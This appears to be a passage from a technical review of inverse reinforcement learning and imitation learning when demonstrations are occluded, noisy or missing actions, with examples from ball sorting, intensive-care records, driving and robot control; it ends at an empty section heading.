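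The new method had its clearest advantage when the hidden sectors changed from one trajectory to the next, as they would for a moving drone. The other two methods couldn't run in this case because they need the same sectors to be hidden in every trajectory. Expectation-maximisation could still fill in the hidden parts of each trajectory separately, and its error fell as it received more trajectories.

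### The hidden grip left a trace in the timing

The ball-sorting learner never observed a grip, but it did observe how long each movement took. Gentle grabs were slightly slower on average. Bogert (2016), in his thesis *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, calls this a noisy, indirect indication, because the times for the two grips overlapped heavily. The researchers added the duration of the previous action to the state, divided into 12 intervals from under 0.3 seconds to over 1.3 seconds.

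They also supplied a lot of knowledge about the task. They specified that there were two kinds of grip, gave the learner a feature for gentle handling of each type of ball, and labelled the ball types by hand. They also gave it a model of how long each grip took, which they built from the recordings using the true grips. The learner was therefore given the fact that slow grabs tend to be gentle, and used it to infer which balls the person preferred to handle gently.

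Suppose both grips had taken equally long. The length of a grab would then be no evidence of which grip the person used, so the learner would have to estimate the chance that it was gentle from the current weights alone. It would refit the same weights and stop at its starting guess, whether that was 20 per cent gentle or 90. Keeping the answer with the highest entropy would favour an even split, as if the person had no preference, and the robot would go back to squashing clay. Other evidence of the grip might still help. Bogert and colleagues mention that the fruit people sort is generally undamaged, but their states didn't include damage.

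The robot needs the timing model as well as the timings. Without the model, six slow grabs in ten could mean that the person is gentle 75 per cent of the time, as in the example above. They could also mean that the person is gentle 60 per cent of the time, if gentle grabs are always slow and firm ones always quick. Schur (2026) proves in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* that data from a single demonstrator is generally not enough to answer this kind of question. His example is a video of a television changing channels, from which a viewer can't tell whether someone is using a remote control or the set is faulty.

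Schur's solution is to record several demonstrators and note which one is acting. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, the viewers must be causing some of the changes. He proves that when the demonstrators' habits differ enough, a learner can recover the hidden actions and their effects, apart from the actions' names, which a few labelled examples can supply.

This requires the demonstrators to differ only in which actions they choose. If one ball sorter is slow at everything, the learner will mistake slowness for gentleness. And if two actions have identical effects in some state, the learner can't tell them apart there, however many demonstrators it watches.

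The missing information may also be in the demonstrator's memory. Someone who has to fetch a key before opening a door will act differently in the same corridor depending on whether they have the key. A *reward machine* represents such a task as a set of stages, each with its own rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) shows how to infer one without observing the rewards or the stages. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer one without the labels that mark important events as well. They establish which trajectories are sufficient to infer the machine, and their learner can query extensions of the trajectories it has. They tested it in grid worlds.

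### Readings that may be wrong

The 2016 method treats each part of the record as either missing or exactly right, but real sensor readings are sometimes wrong. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (Bogert, Gui and Doshi, 2022) extends the method to handle incorrect readings.

They add an observation model, P(ω | X), where ω is a reading and X is the true trajectory. The learner combines it with its current model of the demonstrator, using Bayes' rule:

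P(X | ω) = P(ω | X) P(X) / P(ω)

The learner computes P(X) from the current weights, averages the features over all the trajectories that could have produced each reading, refits the weights and repeats. If the readings are always right, this reduces to the ordinary method.

Replacing each reading with the most likely state and then continuing as usual can bias the learner's estimates. Suppose a fugitive spends 70 per cent of the time in sector A and 30 per cent in sector B, and a sensor reports the correct sector 80 per cent of the time. It will report A in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of readings. The most likely sector here is always the one the sensor reports, so the learner estimates that the fugitive is in A 62 per cent of the time. More data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

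If the sensor were right only 60 per cent of the time, A would be the more likely sector even when the sensor reported B. The learner would then always place the fugitive in A.

Averaging removes the bias. When the sensor reports A, the fugitive is in A with probability 0.56/0.62, or about 90 per cent. When it reports B, the fugitive is in A about 37 per cent of the time. The average is 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37, or 70 per cent. The learner isn't given this figure in advance, but it can start from an even split and approach it over repeated rounds. In randomly generated test problems, the new method kept improving with more readings, while the method that chose the most likely state levelled off at a higher error.

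### The radio tower

Bogert, Gui and Doshi tested this on another simulated fugitive, who carries a hidden tracking device and is heading for one of two safe houses. A radio tower picks up the tracker's signals. There are 11 positions and 12 possible readings, one for each position and one for "no signal". The readings are less accurate farther from the tower, and a mountain range blocks many of the signals from behind it.

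They compared the new method with three simpler ones:

- The first recorded the most likely position for every reading, and so placed the fugitive at the wrong safe house whenever the tower heard nothing. The researchers call this an unrealistic worst case.
- The second discarded the missed signals.
- The third discarded them and used the 2016 method to fill the gaps.

When the noise was low, the 2016 method improved at first but levelled off at a fairly high error. It filled in the missing data in a reasonable way but treated every reading it had as correct. The first method didn't improve at all, and the second stopped improving after very few trajectories. When the noise was high, all three barely improved after the first few trajectories. Only the new method learned accurately at both noise levels.

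The new method also learns from missed signals. Its observation model makes a missed signal more probable when the fugitive is behind the mountains, so a missed signal is evidence that the fugitive is there. The methods that discard missed signals lose this evidence, as a taxi learner would if it ignored that GPS fixes tend to vanish in tunnels.

Even a perfect observation model can't restore everything the sensor lost. In *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, Bogert and Kothe (2023) tested a revised version on random problems with unlimited data. Among runs whose sensors didn't report everything exactly, about 57 per cent recovered the true probabilities almost perfectly. Errors were largest for sensors with few possible readings. Adding a second sensor reduced the average error considerably, because fewer explanations fitted both sets of readings.

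### Too many histories and an unfamiliar sensor

Filling in the gaps can take a lot of computation. If the drone loses the fugitive among four forested sectors, with four possible actions in each, there are 16 combinations of sector and action per step. Five hidden steps allow 16⁵ histories, or just over a million. The gaps in the ball sorting were much easier to fill, because each sort had one hidden grab and one hidden release, with only four combinations of grips. For longer gaps, Bogert's thesis replaces the full list with a random sample of histories.

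Even with restarts, the learner may also miss the best weights. In *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, Suresh and Doshi (2021) proposed a Bayesian alternative that starts with a prior belief about the weights and searches directly for the most probable ones, adding up the probabilities of all the ways to fill each gap.

A camera recorded a person sorting blemished onions from good ones while other people sometimes walked in front of it. About 30 per cent of the readings were wrong. A robot then sorted 50 imitation onions with each method. With the Bayesian method, 92 per cent of the onions it put in the blemished bin were blemished, and it caught 77 per cent of the blemished onions. With expectation-maximisation, which Suresh and Doshi had extended to handle noise, the figures were 62 and 64 per cent. The Bayesian method also learned more than ten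 times as fast on this task. But the two runs weren't identical tests, since the counts show 30 blemished onions in one and 25 in the other.

Both methods need someone to supply the observation model. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021), the learner starts with a rough observation model and corrects it during the demonstrations. In the simulation, the learner watches a robot with a blue gripper sort onions. A passer-by wears a shirt of the same blue, other onions lie around, and people sometimes block the view. A mirror behind the robot gives the learner a second view of the onion. The learner starts with no way to interpret the reflections, but it can learn one by comparing them with what the robot is probably doing at the time.

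When the learner had reasonable estimates of which object caused each reading, its error was very low after four or more demonstrations. The other approaches to the same cluttered scene didn't improve with more data. But the rough model came from an earlier recording of the same task in an empty room, where the researchers knew every state and action. They also had to list in advance everything in the scene that might confuse the learner.

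## Intensive-care decisions: what the doctor knew and the record omits

The ball-sorting learner had to work out part of what people did. Hospital records, by contrast, list the treatments a patient received, but not everything the doctor knew when choosing them.

Suppose treatment A works best for patients with low blood pressure, treatment B works best for everyone else, and a quarter of patients have low blood pressure. Every doctor checks blood pressure and chooses correctly. If the record omits blood pressure, a learner can't distinguish the patients who received A from those who received B. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then infers that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the treatment choices were mistakes.

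The example comes from Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the doctors may all have been right because of *hidden context*, information that the demonstrator used and the record omits. The data fit both explanations equally well. Benac and colleagues assume the doctors chose well and estimate how much information must then be missing.

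### One reward function, adjusted for each patient

The method first fits a single reward function to all the patients, using maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It then freezes that function and, for each patient, searches for the smallest change to it that makes the recorded treatments look near-optimal.

In the blood-pressure example, odds of three to one mean that the shared reward function puts B ahead of A by ln 3, or about 1.1. If "near-optimal" means that the model gives the recorded treatment a probability of 95 per cent, that treatment must lead by ln 19, or about 2.9. For a patient who got B, B's lead has to grow by about 1.8. For a patient who got A, A has to lead instead, which takes a change of about 4.0. The average change across patients is about 2.4. If the record included blood pressure, the shared reward function could favour A for some patients and B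 for others, and the changes needed could fall to zero.

An intensive-care patient's condition varies from hour to hour, so the change has to depend on the recorded measurements. The reward for patient n is

rₙ(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ(k, a)

Here x is the recorded state, a is the treatment and r̄ is the shared reward function. The μₖ are reference points spread over the recorded states, and κ is 1 at a reference point and falls towards 0 away from it. The number zₙ(k, a) raises or lowers the reward of treatment a for patient n in states near μₖ. The size of the patient's change is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers.

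The method counts each number once per patient rather than once per decision, because a single missing fact, such as an allergy, can affect every decision in the patient's stay. With enough freedom, the numbers could encode any sequence of treatments, so the method penalises their size.

### Tests with information removed on purpose

Benac and colleagues first used simulations, where they could choose what to hide. In one navigation task, an agent moves up to a central square and then turns left or right. A hidden fact determines which way it turns, and the learner receives only the agent's position. Two other versions add a second turn. In one, the same hidden fact determines both turns, and in the other, a separate hidden fact determines each turn.

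The cancer simulator involves 30 monthly decisions about whether to give chemotherapy for a brain tumour. The researchers hid different sets of measurements from the learner.

The real data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The researchers selected 1,684 intensive-care stays by adults with dangerously low blood pressure, which gave about 100,000 hourly steps. At each step the patient received intravenous fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), both or neither. The full recorded state had 14 clinical variables, including blood pressure, plus the time.

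In the table, "match" is the percentage of recorded actions that the model predicts correctly. For navigation, it covers only the areas where the agent has to turn.

| Test, and what the learner saw or lacked | Match with shared reward | Match after changes | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: one turn, one hidden fact | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation: two turns, one hidden fact | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
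| Navigation: two turns, two hidden facts | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer: all but one measurement | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer: two measurements and the month | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer: month only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded features | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.6 |
| Intensive care: time and weakly predictive features | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.6 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.7 |

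The navigation results are encouraging because the size of the change seems to reflect the amount of hidden information, not just the number of puzzling decisions. With two turns, the agent needed a change of 1.1 when one fact determined both turns and 2.7 when there were two facts.

In the cancer simulator, the required change grew as the researchers hid more information from the learner. It was largest where the shared reward function predicted badly. When the learner saw only the month, for example, these points were around months 3, 9 and 22. An analyst could use the size of the change to identify when the missing information mattered.

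In intensive care, adding all the recorded features cut the required change by more than half, while adding features that barely predict treatment left it almost the same.

### What the 89 per cent measures

The rise from 63 to 89 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the method uses the treatments each patient received to fit that patient's changes, and then scores the model on those same treatments. Benac and colleagues report no test on decisions held out from the fitting.

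With 30 reference points and four treatment options, the method has 120 adjustable numbers for each stay, but an average stay has only about 59 decisions. The penalty pushes many of them towards zero, but the match would probably rise even if the doctors had chosen partly at random. A new patient has no recorded treatments to fit, so a learner would have to start with the shared reward function alone.

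The match after the changes is also slightly higher when the learner sees only the time than when it sees everything, so it is a poor measure of how complete the record is. The sizes of the changes are more useful, because the researchers used the same stays, treatments and number of reference points each time. The fall in size from 13.7 to 5.6 suggests that the recorded features explain much of what the doctors did, although each figure comes from one set of demonstrations and has no error bars.

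The remaining 5.6 is harder to interpret. Some of it may reflect what doctors saw at the bedside, but doctors also have different habits, and some make mistakes. If a quarter of the doctors in the blood-pressure example had chosen wrongly, the record would be identical and the method would still give 2.4. Because the method assumes that doctors are competent, it counts every decision the record doesn't explain as evidence of missing information.

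The estimate also does not recover the information missing from the record. The change needed for a patient who got A is about 4.0 whether the reason was low blood pressure or an allergy to B. Benac and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using the estimate to help decide whether a hospital should collect better data or use analysis methods designed for incomplete records.

### When copying can work

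A good estimate of how much the record omits isn't enough to tell whether a learner could do the doctors' job from it. In the blood-pressure example, a behavioural clone gives A to a random quarter of patients and B to the rest, so it chooses correctly for 62.5 per cent of them (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The doctors chose correctly every time, and giving everyone B would be correct for 75 per cent.

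Now suppose that B works better for everyone, but the pharmacy runs out of it on a quarter of days, and the record omits these shortages. The clone again gives A to a random quarter of patients. Its patients do just as well, on average, as the doctors' patients did, because the shortages affected outcomes only through the choice of treatment.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, turned this difference into a test. It starts from a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects:

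- Blood pressure: blood pressure → treatment, blood pressure → outcome, treatment → outcome
- Pharmacy: stock → treatment, treatment → outcome

Copying the doctors works if no route connects treatment and outcome after the arrows leaving the treatment are removed. The pharmacy graph meets this condition. In the blood-pressure graph, the route treatment ← blood pressure → outcome remains. A learner can block this route by copying the doctors separately for patients with low and high blood pressure, but only if it can see blood pressure.

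Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a learner relying on the graph alone, copying is guaranteed to match the demonstrator if and only if the learner can block every such route using recorded facts. When it can't, the actual numbers in the data sometimes still make imitation possible.

One example is a set of highway recordings made by drones, which can't see the cars' tail lights from above. In a simplified version, drivers who can see the lights always earn a reward of 1. A learner that perfectly copies the driving visible in the footage earns 0.5 on average.

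Inferring a reward function doesn't avoid the problem. In the blood-pressure record, patients on A and patients on B do equally well because each got the right treatment. Someone comparing the two groups might conclude that the choice of treatment makes no difference. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a driver responds to car horns that a drone can't record. The driver always earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is 1 for every combination of recorded situation and action. A constant reward function fits this perfectly but gives the learner no basis for choosing between actions, and the learner's policy earns only 0.5.

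Their remedy is to use the causal graph to choose which recorded facts each decision may depend on, and then apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to those facts. They tested it with real highway speeds and accelerations, but supplied the reward formula. Ordinary cloning and inverse reinforcement learning failed to match the demonstrator. Causal cloning did match it, and causal inverse reinforcement learning did better. But causal inverse reinforcement learning was also given information about the shape of the reward function, so the graph alone doesn't explain its result.

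The graph itself is the harder requirement to meet, because nobody can list everything an intensive-care doctor notices, let alone draw all the causal arrows. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* that the causal structure may not be available. Benac and colleagues' method doesn't need a graph, but it can't establish whether imitation would work.

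*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes facts that only the demonstrator saw from noise that neither the demonstrator nor the learner saw. It uses earlier parts of each trajectory as *instruments*, variables that affect the recorded inputs but are unrelated to the hidden noise. The learner can then separate the demonstrator's real responses from correlations created by the noise.

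Most of the early work used short, simple tasks. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) combined the causal approach with newer algorithms to handle longer tasks. In their tests, every method that ignored causal structure failed to learn meaningful behaviour.

### How recording more can make a copied driver worse

Recording more variables to capture hidden context can mislead a learner, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Suppose a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and a camera records both the road and the dashboard. A clone can predict the driver's braking very accurately from the light. When the clone drives on its own, it waits for the light before braking, so the light never comes on. Without the dashboard in view, the clone would have to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

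The car's recent history can cause the same trouble. If a driver brakes for ten consecutive frames in every hundred, a learner that repeats the driver's previous action is right in 98 frames out of 100. It is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, but when it drives the car itself, it repeats its own previous action and never starts braking.

De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, in which two clones were identical except that only one learned from the car's past positions. That clone was better at predicting demonstrations kept out of training, so the usual check would have favoured it, but it drove worse. It travelled only about half as far (145 against 269). It also averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, though these figures varied widely between runs.

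Hidden context leaves the learner with too little information, but here the learner has all the information it needs and can't tell which parts the driver responded to. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which fails if somebody moves the bowl.

To find the true causes of the demonstrator's actions, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act with any subset of its inputs switched off, then try out different subsets. Thirty inputs give more than a billion subsets, so they estimate each input's contribution from a limited number of trials. In two simple control tasks, tens of trials were enough to find the true causes.

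These trials need either a score for each attempt or a demonstrator who will say what to do in selected situations. An inverse reinforcement learner doesn't have the score, because it is still trying to find the reward. Asking the demonstrator worked in the control tasks but not in Atari games. No hospital would let a learner test treatment policies on patients to see which measurements matter.

Other methods use what researchers already know about the demonstrator. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the previous action, a common source of confusion, and its method needs no trials during training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look, on the assumption that they look at what matters.

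The same confusion can affect reward functions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot experiments in which a learner inferred rewards from people's comparisons of trajectories. Even with many comparisons, the learner treated irrelevant features as causes.

### When the demonstrator is uncertain too

In all these examples, the demonstrator knows the relevant facts, but real doctors often have to treat a patient before they know what is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrators who, like these doctors, act without knowing all the relevant facts.

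In one of their test problems, an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it (a reward of −100) and the other with a prize (+10). The agent can listen, for a reward of −1, and what it hears correctly indicates the tiger's location 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, it is 85 per cent sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. If it listens again and hears the same thing, it is 97 per cent sure, and opening that door is worth about +6.7. The best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other. About 3 per cent of the doors it opens under this policy still have the tiger behind them.

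A learner that is given the tiger's location, and assumes the agent had it too, will wrongly infer from this behaviour that the agent values listening for its own sake and sometimes wants to encounter the tiger.

Choi and Kim avoid this by replacing the true state with the agent's *belief*, the probability it assigns to each possible state. The learner starts with the same belief as the agent and updates it by Bayes' rule after each recorded action and sound. This requires knowing what the agent heard, how the world works and how reliable the sounds are, but not where the tiger was. The learner then averages the features over each belief and compares feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does.

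They tried this on five small problems, with 2,000 simulated trajectories each. In four of them, the two methods based on feature expectations found reward functions that led to the same performance as the demonstrator's. In the fifth, a rover decides which rocks to sample. With well-chosen features, the learner scored about 20, compared with the demonstrator's 21.1. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, it scored 17.8 or 19.1, depending on the method. The rover problem has only 129 states, but these runs took about two to eight hours, much of it spent on planning.

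To calculate a doctor's beliefs in intensive care, the learner would require a record of every test result and when the doctor read it, and a model of how the doctor expected the illness to progress. The calculated belief will differ from the doctor's if the doctor has misunderstood the illness or forgets a result. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) addresses a related problem, in which the demonstrator and the learner have different information.

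In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans described how such mistakes would affect a system meant to learn human values from everyday behaviour. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong bottle or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner that observes their key presses will infer that they like resetting passwords.

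A learner can also be wrong about how people plan. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's simulations, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she leaves it until the last day. One learner is built on the assumption that she plans well apart from random mistakes, and after six days it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Another learner allows for her giving too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring. It avoids the mistake only because the researchers included that bias among the possibilities.

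A learner that predicts people's actions accurately can still make errors like these. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person loves boring jobs predicts the right action 99 per cent of the time. One that identifies the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong may score lower, so choosing between them by accuracy could favour the wrong reward function. They suggest paying particular attention to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which here would be the prediction for day 100.

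## Robots that learn from states alone

The learner in the driving simulator didn't need the driver's steering commands because it could use the simulator to predict where its own steering would lead. A robot in a laboratory often has no such simulator. A recording of an arm's movements shows where the arm went, but not which motor commands moved it or which of the robot's own commands would produce the same movement.

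The robot can find out only by trying commands and observing the results. Researchers call this setting *imitation from observation*. Some methods use the robot's trials to guess the demonstrator's missing actions, and others do without those actions.

### Guessing an action from its result

An *inverse dynamics model* takes two successive states and gives the probability of each action that could have come between them. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, use Bayes' rule to show what that probability depends on:

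P(a | s, s′) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

Here s is the state before action a, and s′ is the state after it. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot computes the right-hand side for every action and scales the results to add up to 1. The first factor is the dynamics, which the robot can learn by practising. The second is the demonstrator's policy, which the robot is trying to learn.

The two grips from the ball-sorting experiment show how much the second factor can matter. The robot arm there got 83 per cent of gently held balls into a bin and 89 per cent of firmly held ones. Suppose the demonstrator has the same success rates, and the record shows only whether each ball reached the bin. If the demonstrator grips gently 90 per cent of the time, the probability of a gentle grip, given that the ball arrived, is

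0.9 × 0.83 / (0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.89) = 0.747 / 0.836, or about 89 per cent

If the demonstrator uses each grip half the time, the same calculation gives 48 per cent. In both cases, seeing the ball arrive changes the probability by less than two percentage points. The answer depends almost entirely on how often the demonstrator uses each grip, which the robot doesn't know. A robot that practises with random grips will get 48 per cent whoever it is watching, because its data reflects how often it used each grip itself.

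The problem disappears when only one action could have produced each change of state. If an arm moves left only on the command "left", an observer who sees it move left can infer the command, whatever the demonstrator's habits. According to Sun and colleagues, an inverse dynamics model makes sense when the dynamics are deterministic and every action leads to a different next state. Deterministic dynamics alone aren't enough, because if both grips always succeeded, success wouldn't show which grip was used.

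### Behavioural cloning with guessed actions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, had the learner guess the actions anyway:

1. Before it receives any demonstrations, the learner acts at random and records each state, its own action and the next state.
2. It trains an inverse dynamics model on these records.
3. It applies the model to each pair of successive states in the demonstrations and picks the most probable action.
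4. It trains a policy by behavioural cloning, using the demonstrated states and the guessed actions.

The learner can stop there, or it can run the new policy, collect more experience and repeat the last three steps. Because the random practice comes first, the learner can start imitating almost as soon as it gets a demonstration. It can also reuse the inverse dynamics model for other tasks with the same body. For this reason, the model excludes task-specific information, such as the position of the target an arm has to reach.

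Torabi and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with programs trained by reinforcement learning as the demonstrators. The learner took 1,000 random steps for the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart, and 500,000 for the hardest, making a four-legged "ant" run. They compared the method with three others that received the demonstrator's actions: ordinary behavioural cloning, a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching that trains neural networks, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier-based method from 2016.

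The learner matched the demonstrator at balancing the pole and did almost as well as GAIL with the ant. It did worse than the other methods at driving an underpowered car up a hill. GAIL and feature matching needed at least 40 times as many practice steps to reach the same performance. Repeating the process improved the learner's results but could require much more practice. With ten demonstrations of the ant, the most thorough version took another 5 million steps, ten times as many as the original practice.

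The same procedure would go badly wrong with the two grips. A robot that has practised with random grips will calculate a 52 per cent probability that a ball in the bin was gripped firmly, so it will label every successful grab as firm and every dropped ball as gentle. About 84 per cent of the demonstrator's balls reach the bin, so the clone learns to grip firmly 84 per cent of the time, whereas the demonstrator did so 10 per cent of the time. If the robot then refits its model to trials made with this policy, it will label the dropped balls as firm too, and the next clone will always grip firmly.

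Behavioural cloning has a general weakness even when the labels are correct. A small mistake takes the clone to a state the demonstrations don't cover, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake.

### Scoring changes of state

In their next method, *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) stopped guessing the demonstrator's actions. They wanted the learner's actions to have the same effects as the demonstrator's, even if the actions were different, so they gave each reward to a change of state, from s to s′, instead of to a state-action pair.

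The method adapts GAIL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. Here the classifier receives pairs of successive states instead. It learns to output a number D close to 0 for the demonstrator's pairs and close to 1 for the learner's. The learner receives a reward of −ln D for each of its own pairs, which is about 2.3 for a pair that resembles the demonstrator's, with D = 0.1, and about 0.1 for a pair with D = 0.9. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to improve the policy, then the classifier trains on the learner's new behaviour and the loop repeats.

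The classifier needs pairs of states because a single state may not show which way something is moving. For example, a runner going clockwise round a track passes through the same places as one going anticlockwise.

In four simulated tasks, the learner did about as well as GAIL, which was also given the demonstrator's actions. Cloning with guessed actions did well on one task, keeping a double pendulum upright, but poorly on the other three. Torabi and colleagues suggest that the clones strayed from the demonstrations early on, before they could learn to hop or walk. The new method is less prone to this because the learner runs its own policy throughout training, so its experience includes its own mistakes.

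They also tried it with video of the simulated tasks. The classifier received three successive greyscale frames at a time, because one image doesn't show speed. The learner did worse than the demonstrator, which had used exact positions and speeds, but as well as a program trained on the same kind of images with the true reward. So the images probably limited its performance more than the missing actions did.

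Like many classifier-based methods, this one doesn't produce a lasting reward function. If training succeeds completely, the classifier outputs 0.5 for every pair, so every change of state earns the same reward.

### When matching the states isn't enough

Two policies can produce nearly the same states with very different actions. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, worked out how much a learner misses by comparing only the states. They used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written D below, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If the learner and the demonstrator have the same dynamics, then

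D(states and actions) = D(successive states) + D(actions, given successive states)

A learner that has the demonstrator's actions can try to reduce the whole left-hand side, but a learner without them can reduce only the first term on the right. Yang and colleagues call the last term *inverse dynamics disagreement* because it measures how much the learner's inverse dynamics model differs from the demonstrator's.

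If a learner grips gently half the time and the demonstrator does so 90 per cent of the time, the left-hand side is 0.511. But the learner gets 86 per cent of its balls into the bin and the demonstrator 83.6 per cent, so the divergence between their successive states is only 0.002. A learner that compares only outcomes therefore misses more than 99 per cent of the difference.

The disagreement is zero when only one action can produce each change of state. Yang and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent could have several ways of moving to the next square, such as walking or jumping. With one way of moving, learners that saw the demonstrator's actions and learners that saw only states earned the same reward. The gap grew as the researchers added more ways of moving.

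A learner that sees only the demonstrator's states can't measure the disagreement, but Yang and colleagues derived an upper limit on it that falls as the learner's own states and actions become more varied. Their method adds a bonus for variety to the classifier's reward. The bonus doesn't reveal what the demonstrator did, and with the two grips it would favour an even split whatever the demonstrator's habits were. It still helped considerably in simulated control tasks. The table gives average scores on the four harder tasks.

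| Task | Cloning with guessed actions | Comparing successive states | The same, with a bonus for variety | GAIL, given the actions | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 80 | 4,241 | 9,360 | 9,175 | 9,319 |
| One-legged hopper | 1,266 | 1,021 | 3,301 | 3,250 | 3,646 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,557 | 3,955 | 5,699 | 6,279 | 5,989 |
| Ant | 563 | −1,415 | 2,800 | 5,509 | 5,747 |

With the bonus, the learner did about as well as GAIL on the first two tasks but scored only half as much on the ant. A classifier that received single states instead of pairs did worse on the half-cheetah (2,897 against 3,955), as the runner example suggests. The scores also depend on how carefully researchers set up each method. Cloning with guessed actions scored only 80 on the double pendulum here, although Torabi, Warnell and Stone found that it did very well on a similar task.

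Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic. In *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, they prove that the disagreement approaches zero in deterministic robot environments, and that the two kinds of learning stay almost equivalent when randomness is limited. They argue that most common robots fit this description. But Yang and colleagues had given the example of a robot hand with many joints, which can make the same movement with countless combinations of forces. Whether the two kinds of learning are almost equivalent may depend on what the state includes. The motion of a freely moving arm reveals much about its commands, but the motion of a hand squeezing a hard ball doesn't, so the state would need to include readings from a pressure sensor.

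### The cost of finding the right action

Even when the states contain everything that matters, the robot still has to discover how to produce them. Suppose a box has a light and A buttons. Unlimited demonstrations show that the light comes on 90 per cent of the time, but not which button the demonstrator presses. The robot has to try the buttons until it finds one that turns the light on as often.

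*MobILE* (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021) uses a problem of this kind to prove a limit on any learner that cannot see the demonstrator's actions. With A buttons and T trials, the learner's total shortfall compared with the demonstrator must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to √(AT). The average shortfall per trial is then about √(A/T), so the number of trials needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to A. If the demonstrations show which button to press, the number of demonstrations that behavioural cloning needs grows only with the logarithm of A. Going from 10 buttons to 1,000 multiplies the trials needed by 100 and the demonstrations needed by 3.

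How the learner experiments also matters. If it presses the best button found so far and occasionally tries a random one, its total shortfall after T trials can grow with T^(2/3) instead of √T. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million trials.

Kidambi and colleagues' own method, MobILE, encourages the learner to try actions it knows little about. The learner trains two models to predict the next state from the current state and action. This prediction doesn't depend on how anyone chooses actions, so it avoids the difficulty in Sun and colleagues' formula. If the two models' predictions for an action differ, the learner probably hasn't tried that action often enough, so it receives a bonus for trying it. Where the predictions agree, the learner has to match the demonstrator's states.

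In five simulated tasks, MobILE matched or beat methods that were given the demonstrator's actions. Without the bonus, it learned more slowly or failed. In a version of the pole-balancing task with random outcomes, it still worked, while ordinary behavioural cloning failed.

However much it experiments, a robot that learns from states alone cannot discover a demonstrator's preference for the actions themselves, such as a driver's dislike of braking hard. This is because, as Kidambi and colleagues point out, two sequences of actions may lead through the same states.

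A demonstration without actions is much better than none. Sun and colleagues prove this with purpose-built worlds that resemble a maze forking at every step, with two actions, H steps and 2^H − 1 states. With 20 steps, there are about a million states. Without a demonstration, the number of trials that reinforcement learning needs grows with 2^H. With one recorded route, the learner can try an action at each fork and switch to the other if it ends up in the wrong place, so it needs only about 20 trials.

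### A method for real robot arms

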